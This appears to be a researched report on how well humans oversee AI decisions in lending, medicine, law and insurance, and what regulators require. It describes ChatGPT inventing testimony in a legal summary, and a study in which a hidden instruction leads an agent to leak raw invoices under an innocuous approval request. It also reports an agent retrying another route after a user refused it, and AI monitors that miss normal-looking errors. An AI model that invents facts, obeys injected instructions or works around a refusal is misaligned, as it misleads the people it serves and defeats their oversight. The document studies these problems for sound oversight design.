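One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, developed on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It isn't meant for urgent decisions, and doctors have time to think about its advice. The FDA still counts it as a device, because doctors can't tell which parts of the record it uses, which variables influenced the advice or whether the results would hold for their own patients. A loan officer who is given a score of 580 has the same problem. The FDA doesn't regulate lending, but a lender that followed its guidance would also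 warn the loan officer when the payslip and the bank statements disagree.

The treatment of risk scores has changed. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software failed the third criterion if it gave a patient's probability of having a disease, a reading that King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* criticised as inconsistent with the statute. The 2026 guidance is more relaxed. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the criteria in every other respect, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples of this policy include some risk scores, each paired with a close variant that it would still regulate:

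| Purpose of the software | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates it as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Lung transplants | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and a year, to help with planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |
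| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology reports | Drafts a summary of the radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |

In the first three rows, urgency makes much of the difference. The 2022 guidance covered urgent decisions under the third criterion. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA moved this restriction to the fourth criterion, though some readers took its removal from the third as a relaxation. The reasoning is that a clinician with minutes to act can't review the basis for a recommendation, however well the software explains it, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Alerts for sepsis or stroke therefore remain devices, seemingly including alerts like those from Epic's sepsis model.

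The boundary is still vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "time critical". A forecast for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and one for 90 days apparently doesn't, but the guidance treats predicting whether a heart failure patient will be hospitalized as time-critical without specifying a time period.

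The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so software can meet it even in a hospital where no doctor ever opens the explanation. The EU's approach avoids this weakness because, under the Commission's draft, having a human reviewer doesn't change a system's class. But it also gives developers less reason to make their software reviewable.

### Invented citations in court filings

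Invented material gets into AI-drafted legal briefs, even though briefs seem ideal for AI drafting. The lawyer could have written the brief, it has no effect until someone files it, a named person signs it, and anyone can look up the cases it cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving invented material by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, who could seldom have written the brief unaided, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, finds that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

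The database mostly counts cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fake citations that nobody noticed. It also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many accurate filings used AI. Charlotin doesn't think the number is large, all things considered.

The problem also seems to be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would total around 200, though late additions could raise the figure. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That means p in the expected-loss formula has fallen, because fewer drafts contain an invented case. It doesn't show that d has risen, and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

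Invented cases are easier to catch than other errors in a brief. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free tool for looking up citations. The tool can expose a case that doesn't exist, but a lawyer has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. To check whether a later court has overturned the case, the lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice if the brief concedes a point the client could have won. Research that Hicks cites found that even the strongest models sometimes make such concessions. Doing all these checks may use up much of the time that the software saved.

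Courts have punished lawyers who filed AI-generated work without checking it. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how she answered a federal court's request for the four cases with 1,395 pages of other case law, and didn't admit using AI until the judge questioned her. The federal court had already fined her $7,500 and found that she had misrepresented seven other cases in the same brief. The suspension also covered neglect of clients and false statements in other matters, so it doesn't show what the penalty would be for fake citations alone.

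Other professions have had similar failures. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI...*, describes one at a large accounting and consulting firm.

### Approval without reading

A person may also sign a draft without having had time to check it. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its false citations. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only the other two. The local lawyer met the condition of taking responsibility, but the false citations still reached the court.

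Approving drafts in bulk can make it routine to approve them unread. Suppose a lender has software draft the decision and letter for all 5,000 applications it receives each month, and has one officer approve them. If she works 140 hours a month, she has about 100 seconds per file. If she spends the ten minutes each file needs, she reads 840 and approves the other 4,160 unread. Those applicants have received automated decisions with an officer's name on them, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would probably apply. The lender can detect this from its own records because time per file is easy to measure.

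### Summaries that replace the record

A professional can read every word of a draft and still miss what the software left out. Howden's advice treats summarising, like drafting, as a use that firms might permit while prohibiting AI from reaching final conclusions. That is reasonable if the professional also reads the original, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading it.

Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that a New Mexico defence lawyer handling an appeal against a murder conviction gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". His brief to the state's supreme court then contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. In September 2026 the court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to the disciplinary board. He said he had made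 an honest mistake and hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts.

He could have found the invented witnesses by searching the transcript for their names. An omission is worse because there is nothing to search for. If software summarises the applicant's bank statements as "regular income, two missed bills" and leaves out the £3,200 that arrives every month, the officer may think hard about the case and still refuse her. Links from each sentence to the original page would help the officer confirm what the summary contains, but someone has to read at least a sample of the originals in full to find what is missing.

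### A score that only orders a queue

Scores can also be safer than their reputation suggests when they only set the order of human review. Suppose the lender receives about 240 applications each working day, uses its score only to decide which ones officers read first, and has enough officers to read them all that day. A score of 580 instead of 640 might then move our applicant from the morning to the afternoon. The officer who opens her file sees the payslip and makes the decision, so the wrong score only delays it by a few hours. It would be sensible to hide the score from the officer, who might otherwise look for reasons to agree with it.

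The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover this score, because it profiles people, so the score would probably still be high-risk under the Act. But a firm that judges exposure by likely harm could reasonably put it in a low tier.

That changes if the lender cuts its staff and the remaining officers can read only 190 files a day. They keep taking the highest scores first, so each morning's better-scoring applicants go ahead of those left over from the day before. The lowest-scoring fifth or so may never reach the front. The score now determines who gets a decision at all, even though the lender has set no threshold and refused nobody. In an emergency department, even a fully staffed queue can do harm, because a few hours' wait may injure the patient.

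The FDA may be moving towards sorting software along similar lines. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper, not yet a rule, about medical devices that use generative AI. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's idea of assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither criterion depends on whether the software is a language model or a scoring formula.

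The lender should also base each use's risk class on who reads the output before it takes effect, what evidence they check it against, how much time they have and what power they have to stop it. A policy that rates all drafting as low risk and all scoring as high risk would underrate the risk of the 4,160 unread letters and overrate that of the fully staffed queue. The lender also needs to reassess a use when it cuts the number of officers, even if the software stays the same.

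## How well people catch AI errors when they review

An officer who checks every loan file protects applicants only if she notices what is wrong with the files. The share of errors she catches is d in the expected-loss formula, and a shorter sum shows its effect:

Errors that get through = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the software gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the 50 errors misses 20, and one who catches 30% misses 35.

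Reviewers also create errors by changing correct answers. If the better reviewer wrongly overrules the software on 3% of the 950 correct cases, she adds about 29 errors to the 20 she missed. That leaves about 49 errors in the 1,000 files, one fewer than without review. To know whether review helps, a lender has to measure how often reviewers miss errors and how often they change correct answers.

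### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers can get worse at catching errors as the software improves. After 200 correct files in a row, an officer reasonably expects the next one to be correct, so she needs stronger evidence before she objects and may stop opening the payslips.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from radiologists working without AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Part of the gap may be because radiologists in that session knew it was a test. The effect of rarity could also be larger or smaller for someone checking a loan file.

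Suppose the lender's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its officers' catch rate falls from 60% to 30% as a result. Out of 1,000 files, 7 errors now get through instead of 20. This is better for applicants, but the officers now catch only 3 errors instead of 30. At ten minutes a file, the review time for each error caught rises from about five and a half hours to 56. A manager will be tempted to cut the review, although the 3 errors it still catches may be serious.

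### Experiments with professionals

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

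Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. Half of the flawed set was correct, so the errors in the other half probably did more damage than these averages suggest. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but a newer model's mistakes may be no easier to spot.

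Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

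The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers' applicants were real people who had received 100 units of experimental money, which then tripled, and had decided how much to repay. Bankers earned money based on how much an applicant they chose had repaid.

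Some participants decided alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their choices still shifted toward the AI's ratings. Participants deciding alone favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women and Italians.

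Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. It cost the participants money, because most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. Participants overruled the software in nearly half of such cases but still passed on its bias, so a high override rate in a lender's records doesn't prove that its officers are correcting anything.

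Review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and that staff reduced this gap to 9%. The effect on accuracy was less clear.

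These staff could compare the score with what they had heard from the caller and with the family's history. They were also doing their ordinary job, with real children at stake. That may be why they did better than people in many laboratory studies.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, gave its doctors much less information. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checks whether Cigna accepts the treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a medical director, who is a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the denial.

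Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

One of the patients, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and then rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

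Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that nobody lost care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. It also said that only "a small subset" of services go through the system (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

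In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna argues that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Even by that account, the review was narrow. A doctor with this information could notice that the software had misapplied the policy, but however long she looked, she couldn't tell that a clinic had entered the wrong code or that the patient had symptoms the code didn't capture. Cigna's critics themselves describe PxDx as a simple matching list, and replacing it with a more advanced model wouldn't fix the review.

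In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the patients' case against Cigna go ahead. The complaint said Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had done so. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed a separate claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified terms in their plans that covered the treatments.

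At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to apply for class certification, and the court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

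### How people approve an agent's actions

An agent requests approval for one tool call at a time, often dozens of times an hour. Most of the data on how people respond to these requests comes from software developers, who adopted agents early.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 study by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures come from a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users tend to step in when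 something looks unusual.

These users have moved from human-in-the-loop, where a person approves each action before it takes effect, to human-on-the-loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. This could be a sensible use of their attention. But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions the users stopped, and an interruption can come too late to stop a payment.

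Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users review poorly. To test this directly, a research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

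A loan officer who had to approve twenty tool calls per application would see her fiftieth prompt during the third file.

Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had missed. Adding human review to the checker would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the checker in this test. The testers also had no code of their own to protect. Still, the sample was large and the testers didn't know what the study was measuring, so these limitations can't easily explain a catch rate as low as the testers' 13.6%.

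Reviewers in independent research were less careless, but they still approved many actions they should have rejected. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action approved about 40% of the unrequested ones. An automated model reviewer approved about 46%, so the large advantage Anthropic found for its checker may not carry over to other systems and tasks.

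*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched approval off or otherwise let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involve both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as trust, because it may equally reflect fatigue or a deadline. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

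Reviewers miss some errors partly because the approval request doesn't show them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can't detect the breach from the request.

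They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each to judge six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
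| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only rearranged that information and, given the small sample, may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The better screens also led people to refuse more safe requests. If 5% of 1,000 requests were unsafe, moving from the first screen to the last would stop about 15 more unsafe requests and block about 55 more safe ones. The trade-off could be worse in practice, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious.

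### Ben Green's case against mandatory oversight

Laws often address the risk of a faulty system by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that the evidence mostly contradicts their assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system because an official has the final say, and when the system goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

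The Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits model fits his argument well, because officials who didn't know why it had selected an application had little chance of finding a fault in it.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval before adopting the system. In a policy brief on the draft EU AI Act, Walter (2023) reaches a similar but milder conclusion. He would use human overseers only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for the same requirement. It cites an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

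Some reviewers do catch errors, as the child welfare staff did. This weakens Green's general claim about human ability but not his demand for evidence, because nobody could have known that the staff caught errors without studying them.

There is a more basic disagreement about what the person is for. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that people in these systems have roles besides correcting errors, such as justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected or taking responsibility. The applicant who was refused at 580 may want to speak to someone with the power to change the result, even if that officer would have missed the misread payslip on her own. That is a good reason to keep an officer available, but a lender that counts her as an error check on that basis is making the mistake Green describes.

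Green's critics could also say that without the legal requirement, many organisations would automate the decision completely and test nothing. That is plausible for private lenders, which don't need public approval for a credit score. He wrote about governments, and his second step has no obvious equivalent for a bank.

### Financial regulators question the human in the loop

In 2026 some financial regulators began to express similar doubts, mainly because of AI agents. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop.

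The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that the FSB's June consultation set out six models of oversight and accepted that people can't continuously monitor every decision as agents multiply. For agents, the consultation favoured "human-in-command", in which people set limits on what an agent may do instead of approving each decision. Other AI systems would watch the agents and alert staff when one exceeded its limits. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together market regulators, had reported in May that some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI.

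The arithmetic supports the FSB's point about scale. If the lender's agent made twenty tool calls on each of 5,000 applications a month, officers would face 100,000 approvals. People took 33 seconds per approval with the best of the four approval screens, and at that rate the work would take about 920 hours a month, or six or seven full-time officers. Within the first hour, officers would also pass the point where Anthropic's testers were catching 5%.

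But overall accountability doesn't replace checking individual cases. A senior manager can be fully accountable for the lending system and never learn that it misread one applicant's income. Software monitoring the agent may also miss the error, because it looks for unusual behaviour, and an agent that scores her on £2,300 is behaving normally.

For agents that make payments, especially with customers' funds, the FSB still recommended human approval or two authorisations above a set value, along with restricted access to payment systems. The choice of value matters, because a limit of £10,000 might be sensible for a bank's own treasury but would let every £8,000 personal loan through unchecked.

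In *AI assistants for human overseers?*, Bowie (2026) reported in October that speakers at a Bloomberg event still said it was important to keep a person in the loop, though he asked how long that would last.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to stop people copying an AI's answer is to make them give their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested this and other ways of forcing people to think, such as a delay before the AI's suggestion appears. Among 199 participants recruited online, those who used these designs relied less on wrong suggestions than those who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, which matters if staff can find a way around them.

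*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two AI workflows with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 82% when clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and 85% when they saw the AI's first, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, so both workflows helped. But the AI alone scored about 90%, so there is no sign that the clinicians' review improved on its answers.

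Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's advice. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A traffic light could also make things worse if it shows green because all three models missed the same error.

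Reviewers tend to miss errors that are rare, and planting extra errors in their work addresses this directly. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for objects that seldom appeared. People caught more of these objects after a short burst of images with many targets and immediate feedback, and the improvement lasted after the burst ended. Several other attempts to make them more careful failed. The burst made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other objects, so an organisation that copies the method should expect more false alarms as well. The participants weren't reviewing AI output, and the method still needs a proper test on loan or claims files.

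Reducing the number of reviews can work very well if the organisation chooses the right ones to keep. Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, AI scored half the women's mammograms for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. The rest went to one, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI-supported method cut readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. Every mammogram still had a human reader, so the trial doesn't support dropping review for cases a model scores as low risk.

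Fewer reviews can also let more errors through. In the study by Yan, one group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 60% of excessive actions, compared with 40% for people asked every time. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

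Reviewers may catch more errors if they are asked to approve a plan rather than each action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work, though many of those rejections probably concern style or approach rather than safety. A lender could test this by planting misread income figures in loan files, showing an officer each figure beside the payslip when she reviews the agent's plan, and counting how many of the errors she catches.

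## What financial, medical, legal and accounting regulators require

Regulators in finance, medicine, law and accounting all start from the rule that a licensed person or firm can hand a task to software but keeps the duty that comes with the licence. If a lender's AI agent misreads an applicant's income and refuses her loan, the lender can't avoid responsibility for the refusal by blaming the agent or the company that built it.

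The rule determines who is responsible for a mistake, but not whether a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Regulators differ widely on whether that approval is needed. In California, an insurer can refuse a scan as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes the decision, whereas a lender in London can refuse a loan without anyone reviewing the application.

### When a financial agent needs authorisation

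In the UK, a firm generally needs the FCA's authorisation before it lends to consumers, arranges loans or handles payments for them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers agents from financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, a company has to work out which of its activities need approval once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. This applies even if the company calls itself a technology provider.

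The legal test for authorisation doesn't quite match the distinction between informing and acting, though that distinction is a useful first test. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists activities that may need authorisation, including financial advice and financial promotions, which consist only of words, as well as payment services and credit broking. An agent that recommends a particular investment could therefore need an authorised firm behind it, even if it can't touch the user's money. The FCA accepts that the boundary can be hard to find when a language model tailors its answers to the user.

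Suppose our applicant tells her personal agent to find an £8,000 loan at the lowest rate. The agent's maker probably needs no authorisation if the agent only explains what an interest rate is, but may be acting as a credit broker if it picks a lender and submits her application. A software update can move an app from the first case to the second, and Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies may have to reassess whether they need authorisation as they add functions.

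The lender is already authorised, so it faces different questions. The FCA expects it to show that it understands how much autonomy its agent has, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the lender built the agent or bought it, though the managers aren't automatically at fault for every error. Under the senior managers regime, the FCA can act against an executive if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. It probably couldn't act against her over one misread payslip, but it might well be able to if she let an agent refuse loans for a year without measuring how often it misreads payslips.

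The lender also has to prepare for customers who send their own agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do for her. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. American banks have already faced a version of this problem with agents that log in using customers' passwords. According to Business Quarter, the FCA describes several ways of giving an agent authority in its guidance for consumers. For example, a customer can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits she has set beforehand.

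### Examples in place of AI rules

The FCA has long said it won't write rules specifically for AI, and the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports that approach. Firms liked the policy but struggled to tell how existing rules applied to new uses of AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, describes good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA took the examples from its supervision of firms, its talks with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test products with its help. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins groups the guidance under the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The law firm expects supervisors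 to examine AI more closely, and advises companies to compare each of their uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA says AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA leaves firms to decide where to set those limits.

In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point about new uses, because a senior manager can't learn from an example of good governance at another firm whether an agent may refuse loans unattended. But a detailed rule about agents would become outdated, because a limit that suited one generation of models might make little sense for the next.

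The FCA may change which activities need authorisation. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the *Mills Review* predicts that agents will put growing strain on the Consumer Duty, the senior managers regime and the rules that separate advice from guidance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will leave the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged, but will review the authorisation boundary within three to six months of the Mills Review's report.

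### Four UK regulators on agents

A single agent can fall under several regulators. The lender's agent handles personal data, sells credit and sends messages, so it concerns the privacy regulator as well as the FCA. The FCA works with the UK's privacy, communications and competition regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) sets out the four regulators' shared view that agents fall under existing law and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it.

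The paper's most practical advice is for organisations to define clear thresholds for when an agent must stop and ask for human approval, but it doesn't suggest where to set them. The privacy regulator adds requirements for meaningful human involvement and logs that others can trace. An agent should also use only the personal data its task needs.

The regulators also see a problem with consent. An agent may compare offers, accept the terms and pay almost simultaneously, and the customer may not be able to follow what it is doing. If our applicant's own agent accepts a four-year loan in two seconds, she may have agreed to let it search for loans without realising that it could also accept one on her behalf.

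The paper has no regulatory force and, according to its opening page, should not be taken as a sign of current or future policy. It defines an agent very broadly, as any algorithm that takes in data, makes decisions and acts on them. The lender's system that automatically refuses everyone below 600 would arguably count, although it does no planning. Since March the regulators have become more specific about agents that act for consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to these agents, and in November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what its members expect of firms that launch such products.

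### Brokers and banks in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has also kept to its existing rules. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that agents may act without a person validating their actions, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and reach decisions through steps that are hard to reconstruct. It suggests that firms restrict what agents can do, track their actions and consider where a person should oversee them, but it doesn't ask for human approval of every action.

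Some of FINRA's older rules do require advance approval, whether a person or software wrote the text. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed FINRA's examinations, must generally approve a retail communication before the firm first uses it. A retail communication is one that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to fewer people count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but needn't approve individually. A broker's agent could therefore answer one customer's question about bond funds under this lighter supervision, but a principal would normally have to read the same paragraph before it went to 5,000 customers. The rule, which FINRA wrote long before agents existed, is stricter when N in the expected-loss formula, the number of cases an error reaches, is larger.

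American banks follow separate guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. Under both versions, a bank should check that a model's design is sound, compare its estimates with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. The new version is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

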